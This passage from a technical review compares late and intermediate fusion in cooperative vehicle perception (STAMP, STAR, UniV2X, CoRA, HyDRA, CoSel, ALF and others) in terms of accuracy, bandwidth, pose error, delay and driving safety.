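The adapter learns to imitate the protocol network's features, and the reverter learns to recover the car's own features from both the protocol network's features and the adapter's output. Camera and LiDAR features may be too different to match exactly, so the loss includes task errors as well as feature differences. It measures the protocol network's decoder's error on the protocol's task using the adapted features, and the car's decoder's error on the car's task using the reverted features. Each part of the loss has a weight of 0.5. In tests on OPV2V, accuracy dropped considerably when the loss left out feature differences, and was generally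 lower and less stable when it left out task errors.

If the protocol network detects objects, both parts of the adapter's loss reward features that help detect objects. The loss doesn't reward preserving information that a car with a different task may need, such as lane markings, unless the protocol network's own features happen to contain it.

Manufacturers don't need to share their own networks under this scheme, but they have to agree on the protocol network and have access to it. They also need scenes recorded with both their own sensors and those the protocol network uses, with labels for both tasks. Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *NegoCollab*, argue that a format taken from one car's network works poorly for very different cars, so they derive the common format from all the participating networks.

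### The four-car experiment

The STAMP team tested mixed tasks on OPV2V with four cars, each with a different combination of sensor, network and task. Two cars detect vehicles, one with LiDAR and one with cameras. The other two use LiDAR to map either the static scene or moving objects. The table shows AP@0.5 for the detectors and mean IoU for the maps, without position errors:

| | LiDAR detector | Camera detector | Static map | Moving-object map |
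|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car alone | 0.941 | 0.399 | 0.548 | 0.675 |
| Features shared without translation | 0.909 | 0.399 | 0.114 | 0.070 |
| STAMP, protocol detects objects | 0.936 | 0.760 | 0.624 | 0.690 |
| STAMP, protocol maps moving objects | 0.935 | 0.743 | 0.624 | 0.723 |
| STAMP, protocol maps the static scene | 0.747 | 0.412 | 0.681 | 0.235 |

Without translation, sharing nearly destroyed both maps but left the camera detector unchanged. A difference in scale may explain this. In one example scene, the LiDAR cars' feature values were so much smaller than the camera car's that they appeared black in the same image. The camera car's large values could overwhelm the other cars' maps, while the other cars' small values would barely affect its own.

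Much of the largest gain, from 0.399 to 0.760, could come from access to LiDAR, so it is weak evidence that features made for one task can help with another. The camera car has the weakest sensors for measuring distance, and it receives features from three LiDAR cars, one of which performs the same task. Gao and colleagues did not test the camera car with only the LiDAR detector or only the two mapping cars, so how much each contributed is unknown.

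The static map provides better evidence. Its score rose from 0.548 to 0.624, even though the car producing it already has LiDAR and none of the other three cars maps the static scene. Features from networks trained for other tasks must therefore have contained useful information about roads and lanes. The moving-object map's score rose by only 0.015, although its task is much closer to detection.

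The experiment lacks a simple comparison in which the mapping car draws the LiDAR detector's boxes directly onto its map of moving objects. The detector has an AP@0.5 of 0.941, so this might match or exceed a gain of 0.015, and it would take far less bandwidth. Boxes would be of little use for the static map, so translated features have a clearer advantage there.

The LiDAR detector's score fell from 0.941 to 0.936. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the camera car's less accurate features and call it a bottleneck effect. They suggest that cars form groups with similar capabilities and carry a separate adapter and reverter for each group. However, the effect is small, and the detector scored 0.942 with a different encoder in the protocol network.

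The choice of protocol network had a much larger effect. A protocol network that mapped the static scene produced the best static map, but it damaged the moving-object map and cut the LiDAR detector's score to 0.747. When the protocol network detected objects with cameras instead of LiDAR, the static map's gain shrank from 0.076 to 0.032, and the moving-object map scored 0.671, just below its score without cooperation. STAMP therefore moves the mismatch between tasks from the individual messages to the shared protocol network.

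### Features for any task

An older approach is to train shared features without any particular task in mind. *Multi-Robot Scene Completion* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this with a system called STAR. Each car converts its laser scan into a 3D grid of occupied and empty cells, encodes it and shares part of the result. The receiver reconstructs the scene as all the cars together see it. Training compares the reconstruction with the laser data, so it needs no labelled objects, and it can use recordings from single cars. Any detector or mapping network built for one car can then process the completed scene without further training.

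On the simulated V2X-Sim dataset, the best version of STAR improved AP@0.7 for vehicle detection by 25.9% over a single car, and the IoU for vehicles on a map by 22.8%. To save bandwidth, a sender can transmit a different part of its feature map at each step, and the receiver fills in the rest from earlier messages. Spreading the feature map over four steps reduced the data rate from 1.3 MB to 320 KB per second, while the IoU of the reconstruction fell only from 55.1 to 53.7.

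STAR's reconstruction loses fine detail, which matters most for pedestrians. Its IoU was about 55 with cells 25 cm wide, but 77 at half that resolution and 83 at a quarter. Huang and colleagues report that networks using the completed scenes still did worse than systems trained for a specific task, because the reconstruction is incomplete. STAR also assumes that every car runs the same encoder and decoder, so it removes the difference in tasks but not the incompatibility between separately built networks.

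Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CORE*, used reconstruction only to improve training. As *Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2025) explains, STAR performs each task on the completed scene, while CORE performs it directly on the fused features. CORE minimises

loss = task error + λ × reconstruction error.

The reconstruction target is a feature map computed from all the cars' merged point clouds. The system needs the merged point clouds only during training and discards the reconstruction decoder afterwards. On OPV2V, adding reconstruction raised AP@0.7 from 86.1 to 86.9 on the main test set and from 77.1 to 78.7 on a digital copy of a real city. The IoU for vehicles on a map rose from 56.8 to 58.3.

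When Wang and colleagues doubled the reconstruction weight λ from 1 to 2, AP@0.7 on the main test set fell from 86.9 to 83.0. A feature map has limited room, so detail that helps redraw a wall may displace detail that helps detect a car. CORE's loss also still includes a term for a specific task. The team used different areas for detection and mapping, and did not test whether one car's detection features would work in another car's mapping decoder, which is the case that matters for task misalignment.

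*Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (Wan, Keen and Vinel, 2026) returned to scene completion as a basis for detecting road users and predicting their movements. The full design shares features, but the tested prototype shares point clouds, which a neural network compresses by a factor of about 34. Sharing point clouds avoids task misalignment because each receiver can run any network on the decompressed points. At the same ratio, the average raw message of 0.96 MB in V2V4Real would shrink to about 28 KB. Wan and colleagues also found that merging predicted movements, which come later in the pipeline, gave less accurate results than merging detected objects or their tracks.

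### Sending several kinds of output

A sender can also perform several tasks and send something for each. In UniV2X, a system from 2025, Yu, Yang and colleagues, in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving Through V2X Cooperation*, had a roadside unit send three kinds of data to a car:

- an object query for each road user, which is a list of 256 numbers with a reference position;
- a lane query of the same size for each lane line or crossing;
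- a map of 200 × 200 cells with the probability that each is occupied, and a second map of how these probabilities are changing.

The car matches object queries by distance with the Hungarian algorithm, and a small network merges each pair. It adds unmatched queries to its own list. For occupancy, it keeps the higher of the two probabilities in each cell. On camera images from DAIR-V2X, all three tasks improved:

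| | Car alone | With roadside data |
|---|---|---|
| Cars detected, mean AP | 16.5 | 29.5 |
| Lane lines, IoU | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| Crossings, IoU | 2.7 | 19.8 |
| Occupancy in an area of 30 × 30 m, IoU | 16.3 | 22.0 |
| Occupancy in an area of 50 × 50 m, IoU | 13.1 | 26.5 |
| Planned paths with a collision | 0.89% | 0.34% |

Merging finished boxes gave a mean AP of 19.6, although it tracked cars better than UniV2X did. Object queries, lane queries and occupancy maps together took 0.8 MB per second, about 1% of the 82 MB per second needed for full feature maps. Occupancy maps made up about three quarters of the 0.8 MB. Merging full feature maps brought planned paths slightly closer to the recorded ones than UniV2X did, with an average error of 3.30 m compared with 3.48 m.

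Yu and colleagues tested planning only on recorded drives, where the car's decisions can't affect what happens next. The car also performed all three tasks itself, so the experiment did not include a receiver that could use only one kind of data. Such a receiver could read the occupancy map, but it would need to translate the queries if its network was trained separately.

Sending an occupancy map as well as queries could preserve weak evidence. UniV2X drops low-scoring queries, but the map can still contain a value of 0.3 at the pedestrian's position. However, the rule for merging occupancy, like F-Cooper's maximum, does not add up evidence from two sources.

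*CERF* (2026) does the conversion in the receiving car instead. It turns other cars' finished results into an input that supplements the ego vehicle's own BEV features, so the ego vehicle can use them for its own task. A tracker and a motion-forecasting model first update the results to correct for transmission delays. Across several tasks, CERF performed about as well as common feature-sharing methods while sharing 95% less data, and cars of an unknown type could join without retraining. The added input still lacks any information that the senders' results leave out.

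### Messages in words

Gao and colleagues propose natural language as a medium that any car could use, whatever its sensors and tasks. A car with a vision-language model can describe what it sees in a sentence, and another such car can use the parts it needs. In one of their examples, a car reports that a cyclist on the right shoulder seems unsteady and that it is slowing down for this reason. The sentence takes less than 100 bytes and conveys the car's intention and the reason for it, which neither a box nor a grid can do.

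Descriptions in words lose precision and depend on the speaker's viewpoint. Car A faces the ego vehicle, so a pedestrian on Car A's left is on the ego vehicle's right. To correct for the change in viewpoint, SafeCoop uses a language model to extract the object, distance, angle and confidence from the sentence, converts the position to the receiver's frame, and uses another model to rewrite the sentence. During the conversion, the message resembles an entry in an object list, but without the object's size or margins of error.

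Rounding alone can cause a large error. Car A sees the pedestrian at about 12°. If it rounds this to 10° and reports the correct distance, the pedestrian's reported position shifts about 1 m towards the ego vehicle's path. Language is also much better suited to describing objects than maps. Describing the exact edge of a curved lane or the occupancy of thousands of cells would take long messages, so language does not solve the hardest conversions between outputs.

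Gao and colleagues tested language messages in the CARLA simulator in 32 critical traffic scenarios with four connected cars each. The driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations, rose from 34.7 without messages to 55.9 with them. Average collisions fell from 0.65 to 0.37 with pedestrians and from 1.04 to 0.51 with vehicles. The team did not compare language with shared boxes, so the experiment does not show whether words work better than coordinates.

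When attackers altered the content of messages, the score fell to 30.3, which was lower than with no messages. SafeCoop used additional language models to check each message for harmful content, compare it with the ego vehicle's own view and look for contradictions between senders. These checks raised the score to 51.3.

These checks took 0.7 to 3.1 seconds with the 2025 models the team tested, while real-time driving requires an answer within 20 to 500 milliseconds. The simulator paused until every model had answered, so the scores do not reflect this delay.

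## Accuracy, bandwidth and position error: the two kinds of fusion compared

### Message size and radio capacity

In STAMP, the system that lets cars with different tasks share features, each car broadcasts a map of 128 × 128 cells with 64 channels. At four bytes per number, the map takes up

64 × 128 × 128 × 4 = 4,194,304 bytes,

or about 4.2 MB. Sending ten maps a second requires 336 megabits per second.

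A box needs far less. Song and colleagues count seven numbers for its position, size and heading and one for its confidence score, which makes 32 bytes. Their V2X-Real messages add one byte for the class. With an average of 36 objects per frame in V2X-Real and 17 in OPV2V, the messages in their experiments compare as follows:

| Message | Size per frame | Data rate at 10 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
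| Full feature map, OPV2V | 16.8 MB | 1,342 Mbit/s |
| Full feature map, V2X-Real | 9.0 MB | 721 Mbit/s |
| GenComm, two channels instead of 64, V2X-Real | 0.28 MB | 23 Mbit/s |
| CodeFilling, codebook numbers, V2X-Real | 43 KB | 3.5 Mbit/s |
| Boxes, V2X-Real | 1.2 KB | 0.10 Mbit/s |
| Boxes, OPV2V | 0.5 KB | 0.04 Mbit/s |

Estimates of radio bandwidth vary widely. Zeng and colleagues put cellular V2X at up to 100 megabits per second and DSRC, the older Wi-Fi-based radio, at about 10. *Assemble the Puzzle* (Wang, Waqar and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical maximum of 27 megabits per second for a V2X link, but reports that the commercial radios used to record CooperScene, a real-world dataset, carried only about 0.7 per link while all the vehicles were broadcasting. CooperScene's benchmark assumes 1.6, which leaves each vehicle 20 KB per frame.

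At 0.7 megabits per second and ten frames a second, a vehicle can send 8.75 KB per frame. That is enough to send the V2X-Real box list seven times, but STAMP's feature map would have to be 480 times smaller to fit. The V2X-DSC codec compresses V2X-Real features to between 16 and 20 KB, which fits within the benchmark's 1.6 megabits per second but not the measured 0.7. Some methods that their developers describe as economical need far more. On OPV2V, *CoRA* receives an average of 3.8 MB per frame, or about 304 megabits per second.

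The newest methods nearly close the bandwidth gap between the two kinds of fusion. JigsawComm, the system in *Assemble the Puzzle*, sends 0.45 KB per vehicle per frame on V2X-Real, including selected features, a short list of boxes, the vehicle's pose and the data used to coordinate which vehicle sends what. It was more accurate than every other method in the comparison, some of which sent thousands of times as much data. Feature sharing can therefore now fit within the radio's capacity, but most published accuracy figures for it come from messages that are too large for the radio.

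### Accuracy with exact positions

Gao and colleagues compared two ways of sharing boxes with three ways of sharing features. On OPV2V, they started with one LiDAR car, then added a second LiDAR car with a different detector and two camera cars. On the real recordings in V2V4Real, they used only the two LiDAR cars. The table shows AP@0.5:

| Method | OPV2V: one car | Two cars | Three cars | Four cars | V2V4Real: one car | Two cars |
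|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.894 | 0.908 | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.483 | 0.471 |
| Boxes with calibrated scores | 0.896 | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.484 | 0.488 |
| Features, all networks trained together | 0.885 | 0.967 | 0.977 | 0.980 | 0.473 | 0.598 |
| Features, HEAL | 0.889 | 0.972 | 0.978 | 0.983 | 0.480 | 0.595 |
| Features, STAMP | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.483 | 0.594 |

With four cars, sharing boxes raised accuracy by 0.020 over a single car, and STAMP raised it by 0.091. On V2V4Real, adding a second car's boxes slightly reduced accuracy, while adding its features raised it by 0.111. Calibrating the two detectors' scores turned the loss into a small gain, so the loss was partly due to the scores not being comparable.

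Sharing boxes improved accuracy only slightly on OPV2V, partly because the test area was small. Each car covered a square of 51.2 by 51.2 m, and a single car already detected most vehicles in it. CoSDH's test on the same dataset left more room for improvement, and sharing boxes added 20 points to AP@0.7.

Results also differ by type of object. On V2X-Real, Song and colleagues report an AP@0.7 over all classes of 0.184 for the ego vehicle alone, 0.232 with shared boxes and 0.276 with shared features from networks trained together. Most of the advantage of features comes from vehicles, whose score rose from 0.321 for the ego vehicle alone to 0.424 with boxes and 0.569 with features. For pedestrians, at the looser threshold of 0.3, boxes did slightly better than features, with 0.433 compared with 0.409, and the ego vehicle alone scored 0.329. Sharing boxes reduced the AP@0.3 for trucks from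 0.516 to 0.490, perhaps because senders often see only part of a truck.

CoSDH found that sharing boxes lowered AP@0.7 on DAIR-V2X. Sharing features usually helps on this dataset, but not always. In CoRA's comparison, a single car scored 0.446 and nine earlier feature-sharing methods scored between 0.404 and 0.636. Only V2VNet, at 0.404, scored below the single car.

In one comparison, Shao and colleagues found that sharing boxes was generally more accurate than NegoCollab, their own feature-sharing system, when positions were exact. They attribute this to differences between the cars' networks, which affect boxes less than features. STAMP's cars also had different networks, so these differences do not by themselves determine which kind of fusion does better.

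### The dispute over position error

Researchers disagree about which kind of fusion tolerates position errors better. The December 2025 paper on CoRA argues that late fusion does. If a sender's estimated pose is wrong, intermediate fusion combines features from different places, and the paper describes the result as an "irrecoverable collapse" of the shared representation. But a misplaced box still has the right size, class and score, so the receiver only has to move it.

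Measurements of plain late fusion point the other way. Gao and colleagues added random errors to the cars' positions on OPV2V. In this table, the first number in each pair is for one car and the second for four:

| Standard deviation of the error | Boxes, AP@0.3 | Boxes, AP@0.5 | STAMP, AP@0.3 | STAMP, AP@0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.902 → 0.935 | 0.894 → 0.914 | 0.902 → 0.989 | 0.894 → 0.985 |
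| 0.2 m | 0.900 → 0.905 | 0.882 → 0.792 | 0.900 → 0.968 | 0.882 → 0.946 |
| 0.4 m | 0.888 → 0.870 | 0.874 → 0.617 | 0.888 → 0.966 | 0.874 → 0.909 |

With a position error of 0.4 m, sharing boxes reduced the ego vehicle's AP@0.5 by more than a quarter, while STAMP still improved it. The second LiDAR car alone reduced the score to 0.639, and adding the two camera cars lowered it only to 0.617. These figures do not support the explanation given by Gao and colleagues, who particularly blame the camera cars' incorrect predictions.

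Shao and colleagues found a similar decline. In one of their four tests, the AP@0.5 for shared boxes fell from 0.873 to 0.564 and then to 0.278 as position error increased, dropping below NegoCollab's.

Song and colleagues tested errors of 0.4 m in position and 0.4° in heading on V2X-Real. Each pair in this table shows the score without and with the errors:

| Method | All classes, AP@0.3 | All classes, AP@0.7 | Pedestrians, AP@0.3 |
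|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.551 → 0.378 | 0.232 → 0.047 | 0.433 → 0.239 |
| Features, trained together | 0.609 → 0.485 | 0.276 → 0.161 | 0.409 → 0.095 |
| MPDA | 0.591 → 0.501 | 0.305 → 0.251 | 0.379 → 0.154 |
| HEAL | 0.629 → 0.496 | 0.326 → 0.162 | 0.412 → 0.117 |
| GenComm | 0.605 → 0.475 | 0.331 → 0.210 | 0.360 → 0.110 |
| HyDRA | 0.617 → 0.509 | 0.335 → 0.216 | 0.442 → 0.166 |

When vehicles shared boxes, errors cut AP@0.7 over all classes by four fifths, to far below the 0.184 that the ego vehicle reached alone without errors. MPDA, whose translator compares incoming features with the ego vehicle's own, lost less than a fifth of its AP@0.7.

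For pedestrians, the order is reversed. Sharing boxes kept more than half of its score and did better than every feature-sharing method, most of which lost around 60 to 75% of theirs. No method matched the 0.329 that the ego vehicle reached alone without errors, so at this level of error, cooperation may do more harm than good for pedestrians.

CoRA's experiments do not settle the dispute, because they do not include plain late fusion. The paper even says that standard late fusion "degrades severely under pose errors". Its claim is that boxes are easier to correct, which is compatible with the finding that uncorrected boxes do badly. The experiments do show that feature sharing can fail too. The table gives AP@0.7 for errors in metres and degrees:

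| Method | Exact | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V: single car | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| OPV2V: V2X-ViT | 0.812 | 0.734 | 0.571 | 0.427 |
| OPV2V: CoAlign | 0.838 | 0.768 | 0.595 | 0.485 |
| OPV2V: CoRA | 0.866 | 0.782 | 0.720 | 0.654 |
| DAIR-V2X: single car | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| DAIR-V2X: V2X-ViT | 0.524 | 0.520 | 0.512 | 0.504 |
| DAIR-V2X: CoAlign | 0.628 | 0.596 | 0.581 | 0.575 |
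| DAIR-V2X: CoRA | 0.636 | 0.598 | 0.586 | 0.580 |

On OPV2V, all nine earlier feature-sharing methods did worse than the single car at an error of 0.4. At 0.6, CoRA also did worse.

### Why the measurements differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the IoU threshold. If a box of width w is displaced sideways and is otherwise correct, it reaches an IoU of t only if the displacement is no more than

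w(1 − t) / (1 + t).

The size of the displacement depends on whose position is wrong. Song and colleagues perturbed every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, so the error between two cars has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2 ≈ 0.57 m in each direction. The table shows how many of a sender's boxes would then pass each threshold, counting only the sideways error:

| Threshold | Car 2 m wide: allowed error | Boxes that pass | Pedestrian 0.6 m wide: allowed error | Boxes that pass |
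|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU 0.3 | 1.08 m | 94% | 0.32 m | 43% |
| IoU 0.5 | 0.67 m | 76% | 0.20 m | 28% |
| IoU 0.7 | 0.35 m | 47% | 0.11 m | 15% |

This fits STAMP's results, where 0.4 m of error hardly affected the AP@0.3 of shared boxes but greatly reduced their AP@0.5. The sender still found the cars, but put them in slightly the wrong place.

Experiments with the same nominal error can also differ in difficulty. *GeoScaffold* (2026) perturbs only the senders' poses, so a 0.4 m error there is also the error between sender and receiver. A heading error of 0.4° shifts the apparent position of an object 100 m away by 0.7 m, and Song and colleagues' test area extends 140 m ahead of the ego vehicle. Gao and colleagues describe only position errors, over a much smaller area.

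Feature fusion has an advantage over simple box merging because it can be trained. A network trained on misaligned feature maps can learn to combine evidence from neighbouring cells, while non-maximum suppression has no parameters to train. This may explain why feature sharing held up better on DAIR-V2X than on OPV2V in CoRA's tests. DAIR-V2X's real recordings probably already contained small position errors, while OPV2V's simulated positions were exact.

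Non-maximum suppression, the rule used to merge boxes, causes much of the accuracy loss for cars. If a sender's misplaced box has a higher score than the ego vehicle's correct one, the rule can delete the correct box. With a displacement of 0.57 m, the two boxes for a car 2 m wide still have an IoU of 0.56, so the rule would normally treat them as duplicates. For a pedestrian 0.6 m wide, the same displacement gives an IoU of only 0.03. The rule then treats the boxes as two people and keeps both, which adds a false alarm but preserves the correct detection. This is a likely reason boxes did comparatively well for pedestrians in the V2X-Real test.

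A receiver that uses the margins of error in ETSI's messages would avoid most of the loss in accuracy for cars. If the ego vehicle knows a parked car's position to 0.1 m and the sender's report is accurate to 0.57 m, weighting the two positions by their precision gives the sender's about 3% of the weight. But weighting cannot help with objects that only the sender sees, such as the pedestrian behind the van.

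### Correcting the sender's position

The ego vehicle can use objects that both cars see to correct the positions of objects that only Car A sees. Suppose all of Car A's boxes for the parked cars lie 0.5 m to the left of where the ego vehicle sees those cars. The ego vehicle can conclude that Car A's pose is wrong and move all of Car A's boxes 0.5 m to the right, including the box for any pedestrian that the ego vehicle can't see.

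CoAlign, a method from 2023, does this with a pose graph, which links each car to the objects it has detected. Let x_i be the pose of car i, o_k the pose of object k, and z_ik the pose of the object as car i measured it. The method looks for the values that minimise

Σ ω_ik ‖z_ik − h(x_i, o_k)‖²,

where h calculates where the object should appear from car i, and ω_ik is the weight of the measurement. CoAlign adjusts the cars and the objects together.

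HyDRA uses a variant of this method for the senders whose boxes it merges. It fixes the objects at the positions estimated from the ego vehicle's fused features and adjusts only those senders' poses. A sender's box counts as a match if it lies within 3 m of a fixed object and its heading differs by less than 20°. Matches between high-scoring boxes get more weight.

With errors of 0.4 m and 0.4° on V2X-Real, AP@0.7 was 0.157 without correction, 0.216 with HyDRA's correction and 0.134 with CoAlign's. Song and colleagues explain that adjusting everything at once can spread one vehicle's error through the whole graph.

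CoRA's own test supports its argument that boxes can be corrected. On DAIR-V2X, with errors of 0.4 m and 0.4°, adding a branch that corrects shared detections raised CoRA's AP@0.7 from 0.537 to 0.586. Without those errors, the branch made almost no difference.

However, the receiver can correct features in the same way, by shifting and rotating a sender's feature map before merging it with its own. CoAlign was designed to do this. Its senders also transmit boxes, which the receiver uses to correct the senders' poses before fusing their features. CoRA's argument about irrecoverable damage applies only after the features are merged. Boxes still have an advantage, because the receiver can move each one separately, even after merging if it keeps the original reports.

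The evidence shows that plain non-maximum suppression merges misplaced boxes for cars poorly. It does not establish that late fusion is inherently more sensitive to position error, because none of these experiments compared corrected boxes alone with corrected features alone.

### Delay and lost packets

A delay acts like a position error, but only for moving objects. CoRA's experiments on OPV2V combined delays with a constant position error of 0.6 m and 0.6°. F-Cooper's AP@0.7 fell from 0.319 without delay to 0.146 with a 300-millisecond delay, and CoRA's fell from 0.652 to 0.365. A single car scored 0.685, so under these conditions the ego vehicle would have detected objects more accurately without the messages. The experiments again left out plain late fusion. In VeriFuse's test with the same delay, accuracy fell by a similar proportion whether the cars shared boxes or V2X-ViT's features.

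Testing both kinds of message with the same delay favours features, because feature messages are larger and take longer to send. At the measured 0.7 megabits per second, the V2X-Real box list takes 14 milliseconds and CodeFilling's 43 KB message takes about half a second. The receiver can correct a box for the delay using only the box's reported speed, but to correct features it needs a trained network, such as CoBEVFlow, that estimates how the contents of the feature map have moved.

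*Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (2026) used a more realistic model in which delay increases with packet size. Cars shared finished results and used them to predict how other road users would move. For one vehicle, delay and lost packets together reduced a measure of prediction accuracy by only 0.07%. The effect was also small for the other vehicle, although the gains from cooperation shrank somewhat.

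Large messages are also more likely to arrive incomplete. Suppose a packet holds 1,400 bytes and the channel loses one packet in ten. A box list that fits into one packet arrives 90% of the time. A 16 KB feature message needs 12 packets, and all of them arrive only 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of the time. A receiver that can use part of a feature map loses less, but it needs a network trained to handle missing data.

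JigsawComm evaluates its system using throughput recorded from real C-V2X radios. On CooperScene, the system's AP@0.5 was 74.5 with the recorded throughput and 79.8 on an ideal link. Every earlier method tested with the recorded throughput scored at least 15.5 points lower than JigsawComm. Much of the advantage probably comes from JigsawComm's small messages.

Other researchers model a poor connection as noise in the data. Zhou and colleagues added distortion from simulated fading and interference to the features. On the simulated V2XSet dataset, AP@0.7 fell from 85.0 to 59.0 for CoAlign but only from 83.1 to 80.6 for V2X-ViT. Their own AFFormer, which they trained to imitate a network that receives undamaged data, fell from 88.2 to 86.1. Robustness to this noise therefore varies widely among intermediate fusion methods.

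In *Cooperative Perception With Learning-Based V2V Communications*, Liu, Chen and colleagues applied such noise to all three kinds of fusion on OPV2V. They varied the signal-to-noise ratio from 30 decibels, a very clear signal, to −10, where the noise is ten times as strong as the signal. With fading and noise, the AP@0.7 for features stayed above 76%, while the score for boxes ranged from 75% down to 10%.

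The result changed when they also modelled the loss of signal strength with distance. Between 10 and −10 decibels, the score for features dropped from over 80% to about 10%, but the score for boxes rose. Unlike the damaged features, many of the boxes were obviously wrong, because the noise had moved them outside the detection range. The receiver discarded these boxes, and the ego vehicle then relied on its own sensors.

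Both studies model the radio as carrying each number in an analogue signal. Real V2X radios send digital packets with checksums and normally discard a packet that arrives damaged. A receiver would therefore lose a box report rather than receive it with slightly wrong coordinates. This makes the results better evidence of how fusion networks handle disturbed inputs than of how often late fusion would fail on the road.

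### Whether the baselines are fair

Most papers that compare the two kinds of fusion propose a new way to share features, with late fusion as the simple alternative. Lin and colleagues say that late fusion usually merges boxes by non-maximum suppression or averaging, and Liu and colleagues used non-maximum suppression. Neither method uses the margins of error, considers the objects' earlier movement or corrects the sender's pose, although a receiver could do all three without any features.

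On OPV2V, calibrating scores and merging boxes with promote-suppress aggregation almost eliminated the advantage of sharing features over sharing boxes when the cars used identical detectors. Calibration does not solve the problem of position error, however. In STAMP's test with four cars and a position error of 0.4 m, it raised the AP@0.5 for boxes only from 0.617 to 0.628. A fair test under position error would need to combine better merging with pose correction.

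The unequal message sizes also favour features. On V2X-Real, HEAL and MPDA transmitted about 7,600 times as much data as the boxes they were compared with. JigsawComm counts every byte and compares methods at equal data rates, which is closer to the choice a carmaker faces. But its messages contain both features and boxes, so its results do not show which of the two accounts for its performance.

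Some experimental choices instead put feature sharing at a disadvantage, such as VeriFuse's small training set and the incompatible networks in HyDRA's plain feature-sharing baseline. Comparisons are most informative when they also report how the ego vehicle performs alone, because in several of these tests it would have done best without cooperating.

### Whether higher accuracy makes driving safer

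AP does not measure how much an error matters. If a car's predicted box is too far to one side to count as correct under AP@0.7, a planner that leaves a reasonable margin may still avoid the car. A missed pedestrian counts as only one missed object, even if the ego vehicle is about to hit that person.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, sort errors by how cooperation affected the ego vehicle's own result. Cooperation spoils a correct detection in a misleading error and fails to repair a wrong one in a miscorrected error. Each kind includes missed objects, misplaced boxes and false alarms, which makes six types. When the team connected cooperative perception to a driving system in a simulator, driving violations tended to increase with the number of these errors. Interference with the radio link also impaired the systems.

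Such closed-loop tests let the car's decisions affect what happens next. *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that tests on recorded drives can't show the benefit of braking in time for a hidden pedestrian. The standard driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic violation.

*Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* (2024) introduced V2Xverse, a simulation platform for these tests, and CoDriving, a driving system that shares features. In its experiments, the ego vehicle could communicate with one roadside unit at a time. *Defer to Plan* (2026) used the same benchmark for a system that also fuses roadside features:

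| Method | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 52.4 | 90.7% | 0.57 |
| Features, CoDriving | 77.2 | 92.3% | 0.82 |
| Features, Defer to Plan | 79.7 | about 91% | 0.88 |

The cars completed almost the same share of their routes, so collisions and violations account for nearly all of the difference in their overall scores. If the car that received boxes had matched CoDriving's infraction score, its overall score would have been about 74. This is the clearest evidence that features can make driving safer, but CoDriving was designed as a complete driving system, while the late-fusion baseline was a perception method added to a planner.

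*CoSel* (November 2026) reached the opposite result with a planner designed to use shared detections. Its planner learns from drives without cooperation and proposes several paths. A separate selector then uses detections from the ego vehicle and the roadside unit to choose a safe one. On 85 V2Xverse routes, the planner alone scored 57.6. Selecting paths with the ego vehicle's own detections raised the score to 62.9, and adding the roadside unit's detections brought it to 70.7. CoDriving scored 59.1 and had three times as many collisions per kilometre.

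CoDriving's scores of 77.2 and 59.1 show that results from different papers are not directly comparable, even on the same platform. In CoSel's experiment, though, the planner and selector stayed the same when the roadside detections were added, so the last 7.8 points measure the benefit of sharing finished results.

The CoSel paper also reports a test similar to the case of the pedestrian behind the van. The test removed all pedestrians from the ego vehicle's sensor data in 72 scenarios, so the vehicle could learn about them only from the roadside unit. The number of scenarios with a collision rose from 17 to 19 for CoSel and from 19 to 32 for CoDriving. The planner alone collided in 50. A short list of boxes was therefore enough to prevent most of these collisions, provided the roadside unit detected the pedestrian. The test did not include the harder case in which every sender has only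 weak evidence and none reports a box.

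## Methods that combine late and intermediate fusion

Boxes make small messages that a receiver can use regardless of which network produced them, while features can carry evidence that the sender's detector did not turn into a box. Several recent systems try to get both advantages. Some send boxes, which the receiving car converts into features, some send both boxes and features, and others choose between the two for each part of the street. HyDRA, by Song and colleagues, chooses for each sender, based on a test of whether the ego vehicle can decode that sender's features.

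### Sending boxes and fusing them as features

Bae and Ahn (2026), in *Adaptation-Free Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception with Unseen Agent Configurations*, describe a system called ALF. Its radio message is a list of boxes, but the ego vehicle merges them before its decoder makes any detections:

1. Each sender runs its own detector and selects up to 20 boxes with the highest scores. For each box it sends two coordinates, the length, width and heading, and the score, at 8 bits each. The message takes up 20 × 6 × 8 = 960 bits, or 120 bytes.
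2. The ego vehicle converts the boxes to its own frame and draws them on a top-down grid with cells 0.4 m wide. Every cell whose centre lies inside a box gets that box's score. If boxes overlap, the cell gets the highest score.
3. A trained network, the synthesizer, shrinks this grid to the resolution of the ego vehicle's feature map and adds the ego vehicle's own features at two scales. Its output has the format of the ego vehicle's features.
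4. The ego vehicle fuses this map with its own and runs its decoder, as if the map had come from a car with the same network.

To train the synthesizer, Bae and Ahn convert the sender's laser points to the ego vehicle's frame and run them through the ego vehicle's encoder. The synthesizer learns to produce similar features from the boxes alone, while keeping the final detection error low. Because objects cover only a small part of the street, the training loss scores the cells in and around them separately and gives them twice the weight of the background. The rest of the ego vehicle's network stays fixed, and senders don't have to change anything.

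If Car A had detected the pedestrian behind the van with a score of 0.7, the box would fill between one and four cells with 0.7. The message doesn't give the object's class, so the ego vehicle's network has to infer it from the size of the box and the surroundings. The ego vehicle therefore avoids the sender's classification errors but can't benefit from its correct classifications. The message also lacks the velocity and margins of error that ETSI's format allows, so the ego vehicle can't update a box's position to make up for a delay.

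Eight bits also encode a position rather coarsely. If the 256 possible values cover a detection area 204.8 m long, each step is 0.8 m, and rounding can shift a pedestrian's encoded position by up to 0.4 m along the road. Bae and Ahn found that finer values improved accuracy only marginally, but they averaged the scores over cars, pedestrians and trucks, which could hide a larger gain for pedestrians.

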